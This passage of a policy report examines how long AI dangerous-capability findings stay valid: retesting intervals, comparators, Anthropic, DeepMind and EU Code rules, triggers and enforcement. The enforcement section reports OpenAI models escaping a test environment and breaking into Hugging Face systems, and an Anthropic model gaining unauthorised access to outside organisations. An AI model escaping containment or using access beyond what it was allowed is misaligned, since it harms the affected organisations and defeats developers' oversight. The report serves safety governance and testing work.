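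The parties could reduce these disputes by writing the comparator into a technical annex when they negotiate the limit, before anyone knows which models will fail. The annex would name the permitted tools, the tasks and the kind of participant. A joint technical body could hold the archived material and propose revisions, which would take effect only if the parties agreed. A fixed comparator would be easier for the body to maintain than a moving one, which would require it to test the strongest rival models from every country under equal conditions. A government might refuse access to its own companies' models or dispute the results for another country's.

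A moving comparator would also let one state's conduct weaken another's obligation. Suppose a company in one country releases an open-weight model that gives 9 points of uplift over tools without AI. A similar model from a second country would then show almost no uplift over the first, and the second country's government could approve it and report full compliance. Ordinary treaty law, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is stricter, because a state that wants to suspend a treaty over another party's serious breach must notify the other parties and give its reasons. With a moving comparator, the second state would not have to notify anyone, and the first release would not have to be a breach, since it might come from a country outside the agreement.

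A government could also loosen its own obligation by encouraging a domestic company to publish a strong open-weight model, then measuring later models against it. Excluding domestic models from the baseline would prevent this, but two friendly states could still each encourage the release of a model for the other to use as a baseline.

A treaty with a fixed comparator would need a rule for when someone outside it releases a dangerous model, because its members would not accept strict limits indefinitely while everyone could download the same help. OpenAI's clause suggests a starting point, but under a treaty the party that benefits would not make the decision. A member would have to show that the outside model was available and gave that much help, and the other members would decide whether to relax the safeguards they require, for how long and for which models. The no-uplift limit and its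 comparator would not change, so any model released under the exception would still be recorded as giving uplift.

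## How often should a model be tested again?

Once the parties to an agreement have settled on a limit and a comparator, they have to decide how long a result below the limit stays valid. They can estimate this from how far below the limit the result was, how fast capability is growing, and how long it takes to run a new test and act on its result.

### Calculating the interval

The safety margin is the distance between the threshold and the highest capability consistent with the test results. Dividing it by the growth rate gives the time until a model could reach the threshold. The next test has to finish before then, and the developer or government also needs time to respond to a bad result, for example by tightening model safeguards or withdrawing the model. So:

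interval = (threshold − upper estimate) ÷ monthly growth − months to test − months to respond

Suppose the threshold is 50 points on a capability scale, the upper end of the test's margin of error is 30, and capability grows by 4 points a month. A test takes two months and a response takes one.

time to threshold = (50 − 30) ÷ 4 = 5 months

interval = 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 months

The interval between tests starts on the day the testers fix the configuration they will test, because the score describes the model as it was then. If a round of testing takes as long as that interval, the next round has to begin on the day the last one ends, and the testers have to test continuously.

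| Monthly growth | Time to threshold | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20 months | 17 months |
| 2 points | 10 months | 7 months |
| 4 points | 5 months | 2 months |
| 5 points | 4 months | 1 month |
| 8 points | 2.5 months | None |

If growth doubles from 4 points a month to 8, no interval between tests is short enough. Even if the next test began on the same day as the last one, the response would come half a month too late. The longest valid interval falls to zero when growth reaches about 6.7 points a month.

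A developer in that position can build its safeguards in advance, so that it can switch them on at once. With no response time, and growth of 8 points a month, the interval between tests is half a month. The developer can also try to test faster, or slow the growth by holding back new models. Anthropic recently held back new models for broader reasons. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

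The right growth rate depends on what the finding covers. An unchanged model becomes more capable only as its tools, scaffolds and users improve, perhaps by 1 point a month, while the best model in the country might improve by 4 points a month. A state could then rely on its finding about the unchanged model for 17 months, but would have to test the country's best models again after two months.

### What the calculation assumes

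The calculation uses the upper estimate because the true figure may be well above the testers' best guess. If their best guess was 22 and they used that instead of 30, the interval would be four months, with roughly an even chance of being too long. The upper estimate can also be too low. If hurried testers missed 8 points of capability, the upper estimate should have been 38, the margin would last three months, and testing and response would take all of that time.

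Growth may also speed up. If capability starts at 30, rises 4 points in the first month, and keeps growing at the same monthly percentage rate, it reaches 50 after about 4.1 months instead of five. The interval is then about one month.

Sudden jumps in capability shorten the interval more. Suppose capability still grows by an average of 4 points a month, but only through new releases that add 12 points every three months. If one comes out the day after a test, the upper estimate goes from 30 to 42 overnight and to 54 three months later. That leaves no interval, even though the average growth rate hasn't changed. A single jump of 20 points would reach the threshold on the first day, and only a test before release could catch it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its assessment of misalignment risk.

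The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the threshold, the estimate and the growth rate are all on the same scale. Growth figures usually come from benchmarks, while the threshold for a no-uplift finding is a difference in people's success rates. For example, the Active Site trial's results were consistent with a gain of up to about 7 percentage points, which leaves a margin of about 3 points below a 10-point threshold. The forecasters' median estimates for later repeats of the trial rise by about 1 point a year. If they are right, and novices without models do no better than before, the margin lasts about three years. If uplift instead grows by 1 point a month, the margin lasts about three months. In that case the finding would have expired before it was published, because the results took about six months to come out.

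### Calendar clocks and compute clocks

A calendar clock calls for a new test after a fixed time. A compute clock calls for one after a model has improved by a fixed amount, however long that took. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used both. The company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model counted as such if either of these was true:

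- Its results on automated tests in risky subjects had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

If neither was true, Anthropic did not have to test further, although the officer responsible for the policy could still order a full assessment. The rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, so a model could need a new test because of better scaffolds and prompts, even if its weights had not changed. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it could not measure their effect more precisely.

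The two clocks can run at very different speeds. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate:

time to a fourfold increase = ln 4 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.63 years, or 7.6 months

The six-month calendar clock would run out first. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the compute clock would require a test after 3.8 months. Using both clocks protects against fast progress in training and against slow improvements in tools, which a clock based on training compute could miss.

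Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, also called for a sixfold buffer of effective compute. At ninefold growth a year, that buffer would last 9.8 months. If a fourfold increase triggered a test, 2.2 months would remain to finish the test and respond, or 1.1 months if progress were twice as fast. Version 2.2 of the policy set a target of about a month for testing and the resulting decision, which would leave only a few days to respond at the faster pace.

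Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that its tests in one domain were not designed to show a sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not make this kind of prediction confidently. In October 2024, it replaced the fixed figure with informal forecasts of how much models would improve before the next round of testing. If a model was just below a threshold, the responsible officer could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before stronger protections were in place. That option came closest to the calculation above because it tied the wait to the size of the margin.

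The same revision lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late, and found that the shorter interval made teams run frequent tests when they could have been improving their methods. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The longer interval gave testers time to improve their methods, but it also required a larger safety margin. At 4 points a month, the extra three months use up 12 points.

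Few other developers had made commitments this specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the safety policies of 12 companies. Anthropic was the only one to get full marks for how often it promised to test. The South Korean company Naver came next, having promised tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less, because they did not commit to any regular schedule.

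### Anthropic's move from tests to reports

Anthropic has since replaced the rule that received those marks. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy sets no limit on how old those results may be. A state that relied on such a report would need to check the date of each test as well as the date of the report.

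Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis between reports when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it publishes an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The rule for internal models leaves out chemical and biological weapons. If a new internal model became much better at biology, Anthropic would not have to analyze it for that reason alone until release, even though an employee could misuse it or a thief could steal it before then. The regular reports also have gaps. Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy's categories, along with its references to cyber operations. A state whose promise covers those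 areas would need another source of regular findings.

The first two Risk Reports came out in February and August 2026, so the gap was close to the six-month maximum. Outside review used up much of that time. On 8 May, more than two months after the February report, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July, 113 days earlier, was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

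Both reviews were about AI research, but checking a weapons finding would also take time. If other states won't accept a finding until an outsider has reviewed it, the time for that review counts as part of the testing time. If testing and review take four months instead of two, the two-month interval in the example falls to zero.

Regular reports are still useful for catching errors. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the August report disclosed an 11-month gap in the company's classifiers and downgraded the company's February verdict. A correction like that would matter for a finding about safeguards.

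### How long a safety case lasts

Google DeepMind has described a different approach. As a safety margin, it sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, the point at which it expects a heightened risk of severe harm. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that any models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), citing the 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

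This amounts to choosing the interval first and then calculating the margin it requires:

alert threshold = critical level − monthly growth × (interval + months to test + months to respond)

If the critical level is 50, growth is 4 points a month, tests are three months apart, and testing and response take another three months, the alert threshold is 50 − 4 × 6 = 26. If growth doubles, the threshold falls to 2, and almost any useful model would exceed it. A developer therefore has to revise its alert thresholds when progress speeds up, or test more often.

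A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett and colleagues reviewed one in which DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They report that DeepMind expected the argument to hold "in the near future", which gives readers no date on which to stop relying on it. They recommend that reviewers ask how long a safety case is valid and what justifies that period.

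They also want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. They point out that DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, because those abilities are useful in a product. The same problem arises with weapons. Developers want their models to get better at biology and programming, and any argument that a model lacks dangerous skill in those subjects gets weaker as they succeed.

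Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of review, with six people working one day a week for three months. A full-time team could finish sooner, but a developer's reply and a second round would add time.

### When progress speeds up

A retesting interval based on past growth is too long if progress has since accelerated. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

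The table applies those figures to the example, assuming that the old trend was 4 points a month and that capability relevant to weapons sped up by the same factor.

| Pace compared with the old trend | Monthly growth | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 points | 2 months |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 5.6 points | 0.6 months |
| 1.5 times (low estimate for Anthropic) | 6 points | 0.3 months |
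| 1.9 times (main estimate for Anthropic) | 7.6 points | None |
| 2.8 times (high estimate for Anthropic) | 11.2 points | None |

A tester who used the figure for all developers would still have about two and a half weeks, while one who used the main figure for Anthropic would have no time. METR suggests the figures may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A cautious inspector checking Anthropic's models would use the higher figure until someone settles the question.

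The estimate has other weaknesses. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Nobody has shown that help with weapons grows at the same pace as general capability.

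Even so, the estimate is a good reason not to write a fixed number of months into an agreement. The parties could instead agree on the formula and update the growth rate every quarter. They would also have to allow for further acceleration, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. Estimating the growth rate took METR 11 weeks, so a quarterly update would need a simpler method, such as rerunning an agreed set of tests on each new model.

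### Two trials a year

Human trials are far too slow to repeat for every release. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the Active Site trial and wrote about it for METR, proposes running them perhaps twice a year at first and more often later. Between trials, developers would test each new model with benchmarks, using the trial results to judge how far to trust the scores. If progress makes constant evidence necessary, he suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out.

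The Active Site trial took about eight months from first session to published results. At that pace, a second trial on this schedule would begin before the first one's results were published. Growth of 4 points a month would also require a margin of more than 32 points to leave any interval after the time spent on testing. Righetti expects later trials to go faster because researchers have learned a lot about how to run them. Until they do, testers will have to use benchmarks to tell when a finding is about to expire.

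An uplift trial can show how much uplift to expect from models with a given benchmark score, which the benchmark itself does not measure. For example, if a trial finds that models scoring 40% on a biology test gave novices less than 5 points of uplift, later models scoring 41% probably do not need a new trial. A model scoring 60% would be well outside the range the trial covered. This method works only while the benchmark can still distinguish between models, but AI systems now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks.

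The proposal assumes that developers can reverse a release. If a trial shows that a closed model gives more help than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in the meantime if misuse is unlikely. That reasoning fails for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The response time in the formula becomes infinite, so no schedule of later tests is frequent enough. The developer has to show before release that the model will stay below the threshold for as long as people are likely to use it, even after others fine-tune it and build better tools for it.

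Money is a smaller obstacle than staffing. Righetti compares the $1.9 million cost of the Active Site trial with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. Models often beat new benchmarks within months, so the yearly costs of trials and benchmarks may be closer than they look. Two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million, which companies could pool money to cover or governments could pay through their AI institutes. Once a trial has its participants, adding another model costs little.

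Ruling out a gain of 5 percentage points would take a trial of about 700 people. The trial would cost about $8.7 million if every cost rose in proportion to the number of people, but many costs are fixed, so the actual cost would be lower. Righetti thinks the main difficulty is finding people who can run such trials well.

### How long outside testers get

Outside testers usually have much less time than the two months in the example. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and checked some by hand. Developers often do not disclose how long testers had, so the published cases may not be typical.

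| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice, which also has a six-month rule for updates, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. None of the periods in the table was that long. One tester, Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time.

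A longer test can leave more of the interval than a short one, because it usually leaves less uncertainty. Suppose three days of testing can show only that a model is below 45 points, while two months can show that it is below 30. With the threshold at 50 and growth of 4 points a month, the model could reach the threshold in 1.25 months under the short test's bound and in 5 months under the long test's. Once the testing time and a month for the response are subtracted, the short test leaves less than a week and the long test leaves two months.

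Testers could save time without losing quality by writing the tasks, recruiting participants and measuring the comparator before the model is ready. They can then use the whole access period to test the model itself. Giving them early versions also helps, provided they repeat the most important tests on the final version.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Each additional test is another opportunity for a wrong result. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of flagging a model that has not changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

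1 − 0.95ⁿ

where *n* is the number of independent tests. It is about 10% with two tests a year and 46% with monthly tests. An inspectorate that tested ten models every month would expect six false alarms a year. If each one led a government to restrict a model or accuse another state, people would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

As with hourly monitoring, frequent testing requires a stricter standard for each test. If a model is tested monthly, keeping its yearly risk of a false alarm at 5% requires a false-alarm rate of no more than about 0.43% per test. The benchmark check that needed 1,570 questions per version to detect a five-point change would then need about 2,700.

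When the developer has to prove that uplift is below the limit, a safe model can fail by chance. If each trial has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless model, then with two trials a year there is a 36% chance that at least one will be inconclusive. An agreement should therefore treat an inconclusive result as a reason to collect more data, perhaps with temporary restrictions on the model, and not as evidence of a breach.

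Repeated testing can also clear a dangerous model. If a model's uplift is exactly at the limit, a trial with the usual 95% interval has about a 2.5% chance of passing it. A developer that ran ten such trials and reported only the best would have a 22% chance of a pass. To prevent this, developers would have to register every test before it starts and report all the results. If the configuration has not changed, they should also combine the new data with the old.

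A two-stage process would avoid many of these errors at a lower cost. Suppose an automated screen catches 95% of dangerous models but also flags 20% of safe ones, and a slower second test catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%. If the errors are independent, together they catch about 86% of dangerous models and wrongly flag only 1% of safe ones. The inspectorate has to count the time for the second test when it sets the interval.

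## Which events should reopen a finding early?

A testing schedule sets the latest date for the next test, but some events can undermine a finding long before then. A developer might connect a cleared model to new software a week after the test, or a researcher might publish a scaffold that makes it much better at hacking. An agreement therefore needs a list of triggers, meaning events that require a new assessment before the validity period ends. These triggers fall into five kinds.

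| Kind of trigger | Examples | Who is likely to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the model | Further training, new system instructions, a looser classifier | The developer |
| Change in its tools or use | A connection to outside software, a larger computing budget, many more users | The developer, or a company building on the model |
| Incident | Actual misuse, a near miss, stolen weights, a bypass of the safeguards | Victims, users, police or the developer |
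| Advance in testing methods | A better scaffold, a flaw discovered in a benchmark | Researchers |
| Change in the outside world | A rival's release or withdrawal, cheaper laboratory equipment | Anyone following the field |

A developer knows about its own changes in advance, so it can test them before release. Nobody can schedule a test for a bypass that a stranger will post online, so an agreement can require at most a fast response after one appears.

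The kind of trigger also affects how much work testers have to repeat. If someone finds a way around the model's safeguards, testers need to recheck only the findings about safeguards. If the model is trained further, they need to compare the old and new versions. Cheaper laboratory equipment could help people with and without the model, so testers might have to measure both groups again.

### The EU Code of Practice

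The most detailed rules in force are in the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume a company following the Code complies with the EU's AI Act.

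Under the Code, developers of the most advanced models must explain to the Commission's AI Office, in a Model Report, why they consider each model's risks acceptable. Those risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with large cyberattacks, so the rules for reopening a report would also suit a no-uplift finding, although the Code has no provision for one.

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, developers must keep running lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or an increase in users, running time or tools. These tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for a rigorous evaluation. Depending on the results, developers look more closely or repeat the full assessment.

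Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code gives five examples:

- A condition that the developer had listed as one that would defeat its justification has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to resources have changed materially, for instance through more training, extra tools or longer computation.
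- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in a materially different way.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Testing methods have improved materially, or something else suggests that the original assessment was materially wrong.

Under this list, a change in the outside world counts only if the developer predicted it or if it casts doubt on the original assessment.

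If a deliberate change by the developer prompts the update, the developer must finish the full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable" time after learning of the problem to finish them. It can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so reopening a finding does not always require a new human trial.

Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources have not changed, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

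The exception for an imminent release matters more now that developers release models every few weeks. If a stronger model is always less than a month away, the six-month report may never be required. Missing the report does little harm if everyone switches to the stronger model, which needs its own full assessment. But the older model may stay on sale while outside scaffolds keep improving it, and an open-weight model stays available permanently.

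To call a model similarly safe or safer, a developer compares it with a reference model that either came out before the Code or completed the full assessment with acceptable risks. The model must score no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, apart from measurement error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different route to harm. An exempt model needs neither outside evaluators nor a six-month report.

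If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the tests it skipped. Six months is too long for a weapons finding, which should lapse as soon as the reference model's finding does.

In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises a review of the Code at least every two years. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have amended the safety chapter. The EU amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August 2026.

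Small differences in wording can weaken these rules. The Code exempts a model from the six-month update only if its capabilities, tendencies and access to resources have not changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires only that its capabilities have "not materially changed", so a model that gained new tools but scored the same on benchmarks might not need an update. The Code also requires lighter tests, but OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them. The document is a public summary of the framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office, so the full version may be stricter.

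### Three events under the Code

The simplest case is a new tool connection. Suppose testers cleared a model that could only search the web, and the developer now wants to let it run specialist scientific software. The Code includes extra tools among its examples of a material change. If the software materially weakens the case for the model's safety, the developer has to finish reassessing before releasing the connection. If the original test already included similar software, the finding probably still holds.

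If an outside company builds the same connection, the developer has changed nothing, so it has no pre-release deadline and may not know about the connection. The Code reduces this problem by requiring the original tests to match the tools people are likely to use with the model, including those already used with similar models. OpenAI's examples of reasons for an update include integrations into its own systems but not into other companies'.

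A published elicitation method should nearly always prompt at least a quick test. The Code requires testers to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. Once a scaffold is free to download, those people have it, and a test without it no longer meets that standard. Whether the finding survives depends on how much margin it had. In the earlier cyber example, a model succeeded about 17.5% of the time with 10 million tokens, against a threshold of 20%, and gained 5.4 points each time the budget doubled. A scaffold that does the same work with half the tokens is worth one doubling:

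new success rate = 17.5 + 5.4 = 22.9%

The model is now over the threshold, so the new method is material. If the original rate had been 10%, the new rate would be 15.4%, and the finding would stand with a smaller margin. Testers can make this estimate the day the scaffold appears if the original record includes scores at several budgets. They would then rerun the benchmark to confirm the estimate.

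A rival's release is harder to classify, because the tested model does not change. Its measured uplift stays the same against a fixed comparator and falls against a moving one. The finding may still be out of date, since people can combine the two models or use the rival to build better tools for the first. The Code suggests market analysis for tracking what other models can do, but its examples of grounds for an update do not include a rival's release. To treat the release as grounds for an update, a developer would have to conclude that it had made the developer's own assessment materially inaccurate.

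The Code is more explicit about rival models where their existence allows a developer to do less. Its security commitment, which covers theft of the weights, does not apply to a model less capable than at least one open-weight model. Several companies' frameworks also have clauses that let them respond to a competitor's unsafe release. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Under a weapons agreement, a major release should instead trigger a quick test of the cleared model together with its new rival.

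### Who notices and who decides

Developers are well placed to notice a trigger because they hold the usage records. The Code requires them to monitor their models after release, and suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, and searching forums and software repositories. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their results by at most 30 business days. Developers do not have to provide this access for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer, so fewer outsiders can discover that a model was wrongly exempted.

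Whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model can contact the AI Office directly through separate channels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Outsiders can also monitor a service for unannounced updates, though this shows only that something has changed.

The developer decides whether a change is "material", a word the Code uses throughout without defining. CSET points out that developers also set their own acceptable level of risk, although they must do so in advance. A developer close to a launch has a reason to call a change minor, because a material one could mean a full assessment before release. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that decisions such as when to stop testing shape a model's safety, yet companies do not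 have to disclose them as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

Disclosure would help, but it would be better to define what counts as material before a developer has a launch that the definition could delay. Each Model Report must already list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. Those conditions could include numerical thresholds, such as a gain of five points on a named benchmark since the last full assessment, or a public scaffold that halves the tokens a task needs. An inspector could then check them without relying on the developer's opinion.

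Somebody will have to judge the changes that are impossible to foresee. As one safeguard, the Code has an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitor the risk process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for dividing these roles. The monitoring executive still works for the company, so an agreement between states would also need an outside check.

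Inspectors could take a random sample of the changes that a developer had dismissed. Suppose the developer logged 60 changes in a year that it considered immaterial, and was wrong about six of them. If an inspector picks ten and tests them thoroughly, the chance of finding at least one of the six is

1 − C(50, 6) ÷ C(60, 6) ≈ 68%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With a sample of 20, the chance is 92%. The developer would have to log every change and keep a copy of each version. The Code comes close to requiring such a log, since developers must be able to show the AI Office their key decisions on request. But the changelog that they submit with a Model Report covers only updates to the report.

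### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information, test a model itself, require safety measures, order a model off the market, or fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It prefers to begin with technical talks and use these powers if the talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models.

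Two incidents from the summer have since become the main test of the rules. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In November, the Commission wanted to know how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could begin that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

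Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but future incidents may not be.

Both incidents were already public when the Commission's questions came to light. Finding a change that a developer had quietly and wrongly dismissed would take many more people. The unit responsible had 36 staff when its powers began, according to The Next Web, while the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. Signatories of an open letter that Uuk summarises warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to develop ways to verify them, including statements about computing use and test results.

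### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states regulate frontier developers in less detail. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer itself defines "substantially modified" in its safety framework. OpenAI does this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which contains no numerical test. A newly published scaffold would probably not count, because the developer has not modified the model.

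New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers less time to report an incident. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that they will have 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU Code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

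These deadlines are little use when a test shows that a cleared model gives uplift but nobody has been hurt yet. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires an injury, an actual catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way. Under the EU Code, such a test result would be grounds for updating the Model Report, but with no fixed deadline. Other states relying on a no-uplift finding would want to know about the result within days, so an agreement should make it reportable even if no harm has occurred.

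Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor with access to the full list of changes could check whether a developer had consistently applied its own definition of a substantial modification. But a yearly audit might not find a mistake until many months after the release.

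### The objection to fixed dates

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposes that developers update their reports only after major shifts in a model's risk. The paper, which argues the case of model developers, objects that reports every six months "are not risk-based" and would divert safety researchers into redundant paperwork.

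The objection was to an earlier draft, which would have required reports every six months on whether a company's safety framework was adequate and whether the company was following it. The final Code requires that assessment once a year, or sooner if there is reason for concern. It keeps the six-month rule only for reports on the most capable models.

The paper has a point about wasted effort, and Anthropic made a similar complaint about its own three-month tests. But rules based only on triggers can miss a slow accumulation of small changes. Suppose a finding has a safety margin of 5 percentage points of uplift, and the developer considers a change material if it adds at least 2 points. Over six months, the following happens:

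| Event | Added uplift | Total since the test |
|---|---|---|
| An update to the model's conversational style | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| A connection to scientific databases | 1.5 points | 2 points |
| A scaffold published by researchers | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
| A higher limit on computation | 1 point | 4.5 points |
| Users' growing experience | 1 point | 5.5 points |

No single event reaches 2 points, so none triggers a new assessment, but together they use up the whole margin. A supporter of triggers could reply that the developer should apply the 2-point test to the total since the last full assessment. That would have reopened the finding at the second event.

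A running total is a clear improvement, but it is hard to keep accurate. Testers can seldom measure a difference as small as half a point, and the errors add up. If each of the five estimates could be off by 1 point either way, and the errors are independent, the total could be off by about 2.2 points (√5). The total would also miss users' growing experience, because nobody would report it as an event. Testing on a fixed date can measure the model as people use it by then, including the effects of changes that nobody noticed or thought worth recording.

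## How do other safety certificates expire?

Regulators of medical devices, security products and aircraft also have to decide how long to trust a test of something that people will later modify or use in new conditions. Some set an end date. Others approve certain changes in advance, or tie the approval to one exact version. Aviation authorities let an approval run indefinitely, but they can ground every aircraft of a type at short notice. The table compares their main rules with those for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act.

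| Approval | Latest end date | What can end or reopen it sooner | Who has to look for problems | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical device certificate | 5 years | Suspension or withdrawal by the certifier | Manufacturer and certifier | 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident |
| US authorisation of an AI medical device | None | A significant change outside the approved plan | Manufacturer | 30 days to report a death or serious injury, or 5 working days if it needs urgent action |
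| EU security certificate | 5 years, or longer with special permission | A major change, or a serious flaw that nobody can fix | Holder, certifier and national authority | 30 days to propose a remedy for a breach of the rules |
| US aircraft type certificate | None | Suspension or revocation | Manufacturer, airlines and regulator | 24 hours to report a dangerous defect |
| EU certificate for high-risk AI | 4 or 5 years | A substantial modification | Provider and national authorities | 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident |

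### Medical devices

Before selling a medical device riskier than a simple bandage in the EU, a manufacturer usually needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to check devices. Article 56 of the Medical Device Regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, limits each certificate to five years. The notified body can extend it by up to five years at a time after a re-assessment.

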